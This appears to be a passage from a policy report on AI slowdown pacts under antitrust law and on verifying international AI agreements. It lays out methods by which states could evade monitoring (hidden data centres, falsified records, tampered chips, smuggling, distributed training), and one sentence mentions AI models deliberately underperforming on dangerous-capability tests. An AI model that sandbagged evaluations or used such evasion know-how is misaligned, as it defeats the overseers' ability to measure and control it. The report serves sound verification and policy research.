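The exception for a "sham", which means using a government process to hurt a competitor without really wanting the result, probably doesn't apply here. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they are questioning the companies' motives, and a company that genuinely wants an exemption is protected even if its reasons are selfish.

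The steel company in *Allied Tube* claimed the same immunity and lost because the vote it had influenced was a private association's, even though governments later adopted the result as law. If AI companies agreed among themselves to limit the pace of AI development and then urged Congress to enact that limit, the immunity would similarly protect their lobbying but not their earlier agreement.

The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence. According to Stan, they argue that the companies understood they were coordinating, because they asked whether it was legal, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court said a trial judge may admit protected lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, if it is relevant and not unduly prejudicial.

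Even if a judge admits the request as evidence, it proves little, because cautious companies ask about the law before they act, including when their plans turn out to be legal. If courts treated such questions as a sign of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop asking them and to avoid seeking business review letters.

### Arguments against an exemption

In the Washington Monthly, a political magazine, Hanley and Rao reject the exemption but offer a way to structure AI safety talks between the companies until "real leadership arrives in Washington". On this view, the companies can begin without an exemption. Altman had said much the same about OpenAI's own plans, which makes the request for an exemption look less urgent. The argument works well for talks about tests and incidents, but it does not show how companies could lawfully agree to limit progress. Critics who think companies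 shouldn't be allowed to do so will not see this as a defect.

Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, says the specialists came from across the political spectrum, but it reports their views in terms such as "most respondents" and "several" instead of numbers.

The Chamber's question was also poorly designed. Respondents could answer either that no exemption was needed or that "an exemption or guidance" was needed. The most common view, that guidance was needed but an exemption was not, didn't fit neatly into either option. One respondent chose the second option while rejecting an exemption, and others said that neither or both options described their view.

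One specialist thought a standard-setting organisation might be enough under current law. Another recommended a business review letter but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well. At least one was open to an exemption, and warned of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without an exemption or guidance.

Another specialist responded that the debate was about the wrong policy. They argued that major developers had already shown they would not put safety first, so the government should regulate AI in advance instead of relaxing antitrust law.

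### What a single episode can prove

Consumers sued within a week of a public proposal to slow down, before anyone had announced a formal pact. This one case shows that such private lawsuits are possible, and company lawyers who warn about them can now point to a real example. The episode also shows that the heads of rival companies will endorse a slowdown in public, which is some evidence of political feasibility, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than delaying a product.

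It is much harder to say why no binding pact followed. Antitrust law may have deterred the companies, but the administration also wanted them to press ahead, and they had strong commercial reasons to do so. By the end of September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. No comparable group of AI companies is free of antitrust law, so nobody can tell from this one case how much each factor mattered.

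The political response may also have depended on the people involved. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters, so another company, or the same company under another president, might get a different response.

The lawsuit also does not yet confirm the legal predictions. A filing shows only that some lawyers thought the case worth bringing. If the judge dismisses it because the companies never reached an agreement, the ruling will not settle whether a real agreement would be illegal per se. Felstead's main prediction can be properly tested only if a court finds an agreement and decides how to judge it.

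### Replacing an agreement with a statute

In November Amodei shifted the emphasis from coordination to legislation. Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people;
- pacing of the most advanced AI.

One suggested limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

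Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute is not a private agreement. Suppose Congress required a 75-day wait, and Anthropic and OpenAI each finished a much stronger model on 1 March. Neither could use its model to build a successor before 15 May, and customers could not sue over the delay under section 1. If the two companies had instead agreed on the same 75 days in a meeting, customers could claim that the agreement illegally limited output.

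A statute would also bind developers that had never endorsed a slowdown, but it would protect only the conduct it required. If the companies agreed to wait 90 days when the law required 75, the extra 15 days would again be a private agreement. If Congress left the companies to choose the length of the wait together, they would need either an express exemption or a regulator with real power over their decision.

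Amodei also listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards these principles and called them "voluntary and unilateral". That wording is legally safer than an offer to slow down if others do.

The obstacle to this version of the plan is mostly political. Some opponents of an exemption, including the *Buist* plaintiffs and the member of the Chamber's panel who wanted regulation in advance, do not object to legislation. But Ferguson was also suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation, and according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

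Other groups want to go much further than Amodei and have the courts block further development of the most advanced models. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology. All of these companies except Meta also face a separate lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

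## Expert reviews that rate verification methods

An American law, or a pact between American companies, would not bind developers in other countries. The agreements between states in Amodei's third step would depend on verification, but nobody has yet run a system to verify such an agreement. Researchers have instead surveyed possible methods, consulted specialists and looked for ways a government could cheat.

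Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made an early attempt. They describe ten methods in three groups and suggest how a state might evade each one:

- National technical means need no permission from the suspected state. They include satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water and buy equipment through shell companies.
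- Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. A state could doctor its records or move the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.
- Hardware-dependent methods use chips that report where they are or whether someone is using them for a forbidden purpose. A state could modify the chips or fake their location.

Wasil and colleagues concluded that no single method is foolproof, but several together could make up for one another's weaknesses. States could start with national technical means, which they have used for decades to check other agreements. Inspections would give more assurance if states allowed them. Wasil and colleagues considered the hardware methods a long-term goal, partly because the advanced chips already in use lack the necessary features.

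Three later reviews examine the methods in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each method would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, organises the methods into six layers. Harack and colleagues at Oxford rate whole agreements rather than single methods.

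### What the reviewers assumed

The reviewers considered different agreements. Wasil and colleagues assumed an agreement that limits training runs and data centres. Scher and Thiergart chose three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and proving that a model's safety test results are genuine. They chose these goals to illustrate the available methods well and do not claim that these are the best goals for a treaty.

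Baker and colleagues considered any rule that a verifier can check by examining models, data and code, such as one requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before wide release. They covered only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a small group secretly running a stolen model would mostly fall outside their scheme.

Harack and colleagues compared five families of agreement. They judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal, as well as agreements to share knowledge or chips if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. They judged that agreements to detect AI emergencies jointly were not verifiable in 2025 but might be after five years of serious effort.

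All four reviews assume that a state might cheat deliberately, but Wasil and colleagues do not specify its budget or skills. Scher and Thiergart imagine one of the most capable states, with physical access to its own chips, spending billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating verification. They want verification to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Baker and colleagues add that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies could help their government cheat.

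Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers can spread a training run across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
2. Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
4. A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

The reviewers also reached their judgments in different ways. Wasil and colleagues read the literature, spoke informally to experts and said that their process was not systematic. Scher and Thiergart did much the same and then made their own estimates, which they called preliminary and quick. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, mostly to check their own findings for errors, and considered on paper how each method might be defeated. Harack and colleagues asked which methods would still work if all four of their pessimistic assumptions came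 true.

### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, rely on compute accounting. The verifier locates every large stock of AI chips, accounts for how their owners used them, and treats unexplained use as a warning. The verifier can rule out a forbidden training run by showing that the unexplained compute is too small for one, so it doesn't have to catch a run in progress.

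Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. As in the earlier example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the verifier confirms what 90% of that capacity was used for, about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained, which is below the limit. If the verifier confirms only 80%, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unexplained, which is enough for a forbidden run, so the owner would have to explain more of the data centre's use.

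The verifier must also add up the unexplained compute from different sites. Ten such data centres, each with 90% of its compute explained, would together have about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, more than eight times the limit. If developers can train one model across all ten, they could use that compute to exceed the limit.

The sums are harder in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Scher and Thiergart give 40% of the maximum as an example for training. A data centre whose operator declared all its work could therefore seem to have more than half its capacity unexplained, unless the verifier knows how fast the chips should run on that work. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest developer could hide other work by claiming that it was repeated calculation.

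Baker and colleagues would account for chips instead of electricity, which has too many other uses. They divide the verifier's work into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the owner has described the declared uses truthfully.
2. Test whether those uses obey the rules.
3. Check that declared data centres have no large undeclared uses.
4. Check that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A cheater has to defeat the verifier at only one task. Suppose the verifier would catch 95% of violations at each of the first three tasks but only 30% of hidden chip stocks. A sensible cheater would hide chips, and the system would have about a 30% chance of catching the violation. Spending more on the first three tasks would hardly help.

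### The six layers

Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, complete all four tasks without help. They propose six, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others:

1. Security features inside the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved control software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. This gives the most direct view of a computation, and could expose a false declaration even if every employee stayed silent. But researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
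2. Network taps. Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. If a manufacturer had secretly built chips that sign false records, the traffic could still reveal the real computation. The taps are useless if the owner encrypts the traffic and withholds the key, and the strongest versions would require new designs for the equipment around the chips.
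3. Analog sensors. These measure physical signs of activity, such as power use and temperature, while the verifier repeats parts of the declared work on trusted chips. If encryption defeats the taps, the sensors could still show that the chips used more power than the declared work needs. A small violation might disappear in the margin of error.
4. Whistleblower programmes. A secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, but people would have to build and run it, and one of them might report it. Employees could also reveal that someone had sabotaged the chips or sensors. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254.
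5. Interviews. If nobody comes forward, inspectors can question staff separately and look for inconsistent answers. This fails if the staff can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.
6. National intelligence. If a government refuses interviews or frightens its employees into silence, foreign agencies can still recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers. Countries with weaker agencies may have no way to check what the stronger ones report.

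Baker and colleagues treat 15 methods, including satellite images, financial audits and security cameras, only as supplements because they consider them too limited or too easy to evade. These methods can still help indirectly. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and their staff could reveal the project.

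The layers are less independent than Baker and colleagues suggest when they call them "largely independent". Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence are weaker if a government uses a small, loyal team, and AI could make such teams more common by doing more of the engineering. The three technical layers also share a weakness, because taps and sensors can only monitor chips whose location the verifier knows. Special locks could disable hidden chips, but a state might still have older chips without these locks.

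The difference matters a great deal. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the figure would be 25%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

### The ratings compared

Scher and Thiergart are the only reviewers to give a rating and a development time for each method. "High" means they know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. "Low" means the method is a very difficult technical project or especially hard to get governments to accept. The development times cover design and implementation.

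MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, adds a few comments on later developments.

| Method or agreement | Scher and Thiergart | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | High, under 1 year | Wasil and colleagues: strong if states grant access, but intrusive |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | Baker and colleagues: a supplement only |
| Whistleblower programmes | High, under 1 year | Baker and colleagues: ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
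| Interviews with staff | High, under 1 year | Baker and colleagues: simple, but effectiveness unclear |
| Chips that report their location by exchanging signals with servers | High, 2–4 years | Wasil and colleagues: promising in the long term |
| A monitoring device sealed in with the chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Baker and colleagues: a state could probably get round such devices until research advances |
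| Repeating parts of the declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Baker and colleagues: technical problems remain unsolved |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium, 1–4 years | MIRI: a determined state might still train on today's specialised chips |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium, 1–4 years | MIRI: today's chips may not withstand an attack by a state |
| Rules on computation in data centres | Probably feasible even soon, with strong political will | Harack and colleagues: no in 2025, yes after five years of serious effort |
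| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Outside their scope | Harack and colleagues: very limited in 2025, limited after five years |

Many of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Scher and Thiergart rate a method "High" if states could put it into practice, largely regardless of how often it would catch a cheat. For example, they give their top rating to a developer's own unchecked report of its test results, although they say it provides very little confidence. Satellite images can therefore be both highly feasible, as Scher and Thiergart say, and easy to evade, as Baker and colleagues say.

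The development times are also less precise than they appear. Scher and Thiergart write that designing and testing one version of the sealed monitoring device could take less than two years. Elsewhere they estimate one to three years for adding such a device to existing chips, and two to five for the general design. These figures cover somewhat different work, but a government that planned around the lowest could wait years longer than it expected. They estimate "1–100? years" for training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break a treaty.

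Baker and colleagues list the problems that researchers still have to solve, such as detecting code designed to fool the verifier's checks, but give no comparable timetable. Leaving out a timetable is less convenient for a government but probably more honest, since nobody knows how long an unsolved problem will take.

Proving that the tested model is the one in use would not show that the test was any good. Scher and Thiergart note that developers may deliberately make a model perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or the model may do so itself. They think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced AI. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI systems' abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

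### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

The most important disagreement is about physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for immature technology, and MIRI writes that inspections could begin almost immediately. But Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025. These views may both be right, depending on what the inspectors have to find out.

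The reviewers mostly agree that inspection would work if inspectors only had to count declared chips, which would require no new technology. Each country would report its data centres and keep a register of its chips. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the registered chips, and cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from moving the rest.

Inspectors are much less useful for finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues treat searches for undeclared sites as a supplement because a state could conceal a site or divide its chips among many small ones. Scher and Thiergart don't rely on these searches either. They calculate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out.

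Both reviews recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so states could track new ones fairly easily. But Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed, and they knew of no central record of their locations. Until states find most of the existing chips, inspectors can confirm only what a government chooses to declare.

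The reviewers disagree most about whether inspectors can find out what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector could read the code, which requires no new technology. But the inspector might also see the model itself, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors could live at the data centre, with little contact with home, until the secrets were out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. Even then, an inspector might not be sure that the chips were running the code shown on the screen.

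Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may cover military and intelligence work, which rules out this solution because no army is likely to let a rival's inspector read the code of its intelligence systems. They instead propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could test secret information without revealing it. States would have to build all of this first, so they could not yet verify such a treaty in 2025.

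The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such governments might let foreign inspectors read their code, and verification could then begin within a year or so. For governments that are worried but less determined, the five years of preparation in the Oxford review are a better guide.

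Scher and Thiergart's proposal to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips might avoid this choice. Connections would be fast inside each group and very slow between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart rate the method "High", at under a year.

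They also identify two weaknesses. Researchers are learning to train models over slower connections, which could make the limits useless. Strict limits might also prevent ordinary users from producing images and video with AI. The proposal deserves an early trial because it is cheap to test, but a government shouldn't rely on it alone.

### How much to trust the experts

The reviews broadly agree that states could verify some important rules if they prepared well. But the reviewers did not work separately, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Aaron Scher helped write the MIRI and Oxford reviews, and Miles Brundage helped write the RAND and Oxford reviews. Wasil and colleagues thank Mauricio Baker, lead author of the RAND review, for some of their ideas. Scher and Thiergart thank Baker and Ben Harack, lead author of the Oxford review, and cite drafts of both their reviews. Baker and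 colleagues thank Harack, Scher and Thiergart.

Four reviews from one circle of colleagues can repeat the same mistake, though such overlap is normal in a small field and these researchers may well know the subject best. The 18 interviews at RAND help because they brought in specialists in computer security and hardware, several of whom said the problem differed from the threats they usually study. But the interviewees mainly commented on findings the authors had already drafted, so the interviews do not show what a panel of experts would have concluded independently.

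Some reviewers may also want verification to work. MIRI wants an international agreement, and people who study verification probably tend to think it worthwhile. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, and Scher and Thiergart state low confidence in most of their own ratings and call the assumptions behind them "very optimistic". But the problems these reviewers report deserve more weight than their hopeful dates.

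The experts also have no record of successful predictions in this field, because nobody has finished building most of these systems. Scher and Thiergart published their estimates two years ago, but the time since then doesn't test them because they assumed a major government effort that has not taken place.

Spending so far falls far short of that assumption. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible monitoring hardware, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. If an expert costs $300,000 a year, the 200 experts at the upper end of a "Medium" rating would cost $60 million for a single method.

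The most serious weakness is that hardly anyone has seriously tried to break these systems. Baker and colleagues found a plausible defence against every form of cheating they could identify, but a determined state may think of one they missed. Computer security gives good reason for caution, since in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device that had a high official certification. Intel also reported that in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's technologies for protecting computations.

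In at least one practical trial of a related method, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. This shows that the basic technique can work between willing partners, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. They recommend pilot programmes, then test attacks by leading security experts or intelligence agencies, and only then large-scale manufacturing.

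Even a system that withstood those attacks might not remain secure. Scher and Thiergart warn that much more capable AI could find new ways to break cryptography or make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. States can update software quickly, but replacing millions of chips takes years, so a treaty that depends on features built into chips would recover slowly if someone found a way around them.

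## Estimates of how much computing power could be hidden

The expert reviewers thought hidden chips would be hard to find but gave few numerical estimates. Other researchers have estimated how many chips a forbidden training run would need, how large a site must be before outsiders notice it, and how many of the world's chips have no known owner. Their estimates suggest that a state would struggle to hide a single enormous data centre, but nobody can currently rule out a hidden stock of chips large enough for a forbidden run.

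### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state decides to carry out a run of about that size in secret. It uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers have adopted as a unit of compute, and which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Assume, as before, that each chip achieves 40% of its maximum speed:

1. Each chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 operations in a day, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
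2. The run therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 100 days, the state needs about 29,000 chips.
4. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, as much as 34,000 average American homes.

With only 1,000 chips, the run would take about eight years.

Newer chips make the run easier to hide. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling. Each B200 is therefore about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 and draws about 2.25 kilowatts.

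| Chip | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 7.9 years |
| B200 | 12,900 | 29 megawatts | 3.5 years |
| B200, 8-bit arithmetic | 6,400 | 14 megawatts | 1.8 years |

The last row assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but which chips usually process about twice as fast. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, the major developers now widely train this way.

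A state could also use fewer chips for longer, but a very long run achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the longest run worth starting, in years, as 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of chips' value for money, algorithms' efficiency and spending. This is about four and a half months at today's rates, and Rahman estimates about two years under a strict treaty that slowed all three.

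A treaty that slows AI progress therefore gives a violator more time. Over two years, the same run needs only about 3,900 H100s, which draw about 5.5 megawatts.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China would:

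- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP;
- approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the last limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its maximum speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster working alone would therefore be too slow to be of much use for a banned training run.

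Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, so the draft is cautious. It would ban repeating the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues say their numbers should be "treated only as guesses".

A low limit also makes violations harder to detect. Under the assumptions of the first example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 290 H100s for 100 days and draws 0.4 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A site with 290 H100s could therefore break their treaty and still be smaller than any they are confident of finding.

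### Where tracking and detection break down

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how enforcement changes as the size of a possible violation shrinks. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Their starting point is that any group of chips capable of breaking a treaty must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- Keep monitored chips within the rules. Inspectors, cameras, sensors and devices on the chips would watch what the chips were doing. If these left too much doubt, the authorities could cut the power to the whole site.
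- Bring new chips under control. Authorities would track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. This is practical because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. As a last resort, governments could halt production.
- Find existing chips that nobody has declared. Owners would declare most of their chips when the treaty began, and investigators would search for the rest.

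Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into these tasks. The eight include MIRI's draft and all four expert reviews of verification methods. They found that the proposals focus mainly on monitored chips and less on new and hidden ones. Only four of the eight limit the size of a training run. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal's is 10²⁵, and the other two set theirs at 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 290,000 H100s and 400 megawatts for 100 days.

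Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They find no clear breaking point for monitoring declared chips or tracking new ones, because authorities deal with each chip individually. These measures would still cost more as more people became able to break the treaty. Secret chip factories might one day become possible, but they would be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

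Outsiders can usually find an unconcealed site if it has at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100s) and draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is hiding its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 29,000 chips in the first example fall within that range.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test in which a computer program, using satellite images, recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is good evidence that data centres above 10 megawatts can be detected, but four misses are too few to show that smaller ones cannot be, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

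Koopmanschap and Barten study only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty questions, although they acknowledge that these may stop enforcement before the technical limits do. The omission matters most for detection. A state can use satellites without permission, but it needs access to its rival's airspace to fly a drone over a suspicious building, and help from the local electricity company to read the meter.

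The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. Its conclusion that monitoring and tracking are technically sufficient therefore applies to a treaty that governments are already carrying out honestly. The paper describes detection as the weakest part but does not recommend that researchers concentrate on it, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

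### What satellites and electricity meters show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can learn from commercial satellite images of very large data centers (at least 50 to 100 megawatts). The main halls, substations, backup generators and cooling equipment are often visible, and a series of images shows how fast construction is progressing. The chips are indoors, so the analyst has to estimate their number from the power and cooling equipment.

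That estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, uses satellite images and company statements to estimate the site's capacity. It puts the power available for computers at 170 megawatts and the compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site's Huawei chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. With B200 servers, 170 megawatts could supply more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knew the power but not the chips could be wrong about the compute by a factor of more than two.

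Electricity records can help find much smaller sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. They also run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing, so a utility could easily notice a customer running them.

This kind of search has a precedent. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the thefts by more than 80%.

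Meters would not directly reveal chips that shared a larger customer's supply, so a government would also need inspections. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 16-chip clusters would need about 130 sites, and that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide such a cluster. A random visit to one of those 235,000 sites would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. After 5,400 visits, the chance of having missed them all falls to 5%. Over two years, that would be about 2,700 inspections a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out roughly 30,000 a year.

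Smaller violations are harder to catch this way because they use fewer sites. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall's estimate rises to about 24,000 inspections a year.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise hidden chips, that the electricity records are accurate, and that nobody generates their own power. They are therefore most useful to a government searching its own territory for private actors hiding chips. A government that was itself cheating could falsify the records or choose which buildings inspectors saw.

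### The unexplained part of the chip stock

Investigators can also work from the number of chips made. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and smaller or unknown owners hold the others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million could perform more than 30 runs like the first example at once.

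The remainder is very uncertain because it is the difference between two large estimates. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives Nvidia's numbers from its revenue and estimated product prices. In most of Epoch AI's sales ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated its total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for.

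Even a much better estimate could not rule out a hidden run. The 29,000 chips in the first example are 0.14% of 20.2 million, so a count accurate to within 1% could still miss several times that many. The problem is worse for a verifier checking the United States than for one checking China. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while China has about 10%. To rule out a hidden run, a treaty would need a register of individual chips.

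Smuggling shows how many chips can slip past existing controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the central figure combines two methods:

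- Known cases. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips. The result is about 530,000.
- The Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by their estimated sales, and added chips that buyers import for themselves. The result is about 700,000.

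The assumption that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips is mostly a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible. The market method also relies on weak data. An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

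Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it could have other causes.

The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, which many buyers own. A treaty that China enforced could lead to the disclosure of these chips. But an American verifier could not use legal sales records alone to check whether China had declared all its chips.

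### What weakens the estimates over time

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical reduction of about threefold each year. At that rate, a state could match the model in the first example with 9,600 H100s after one year and 3,200 after two. The site with 3,200 chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts, below the size that satellites can reliably detect. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, as Rahman assumes, the site would take about three and a half years to fall below 10 megawatts. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms, which MIRI admits is controversial. A single breakthrough could still make these estimates wrong. One study MIRI cites credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving.

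Developers can also spread training over several sites. Rahman, of MIRI, concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training, even using only sites too small to need registration. This is less efficient than training in one place, and the cost rises steeply for the largest runs.

Rahman's conclusion relies on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of the relevant kind used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the efficiency figures come from even smaller experiments, in which no more than 16 copies of a model trained together. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

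Rahman also writes that electrical monitoring would not reveal such small sites, but Parshall disagrees. Parshall has the better evidence where a government controls the grid and wants to find the chips, since utilities have already found secret loads of this size. Rahman's view is the safer assumption where the government itself is suspected of hiding the chips. The two agree on the size of the problem partly because Parshall uses Rahman's simulator.

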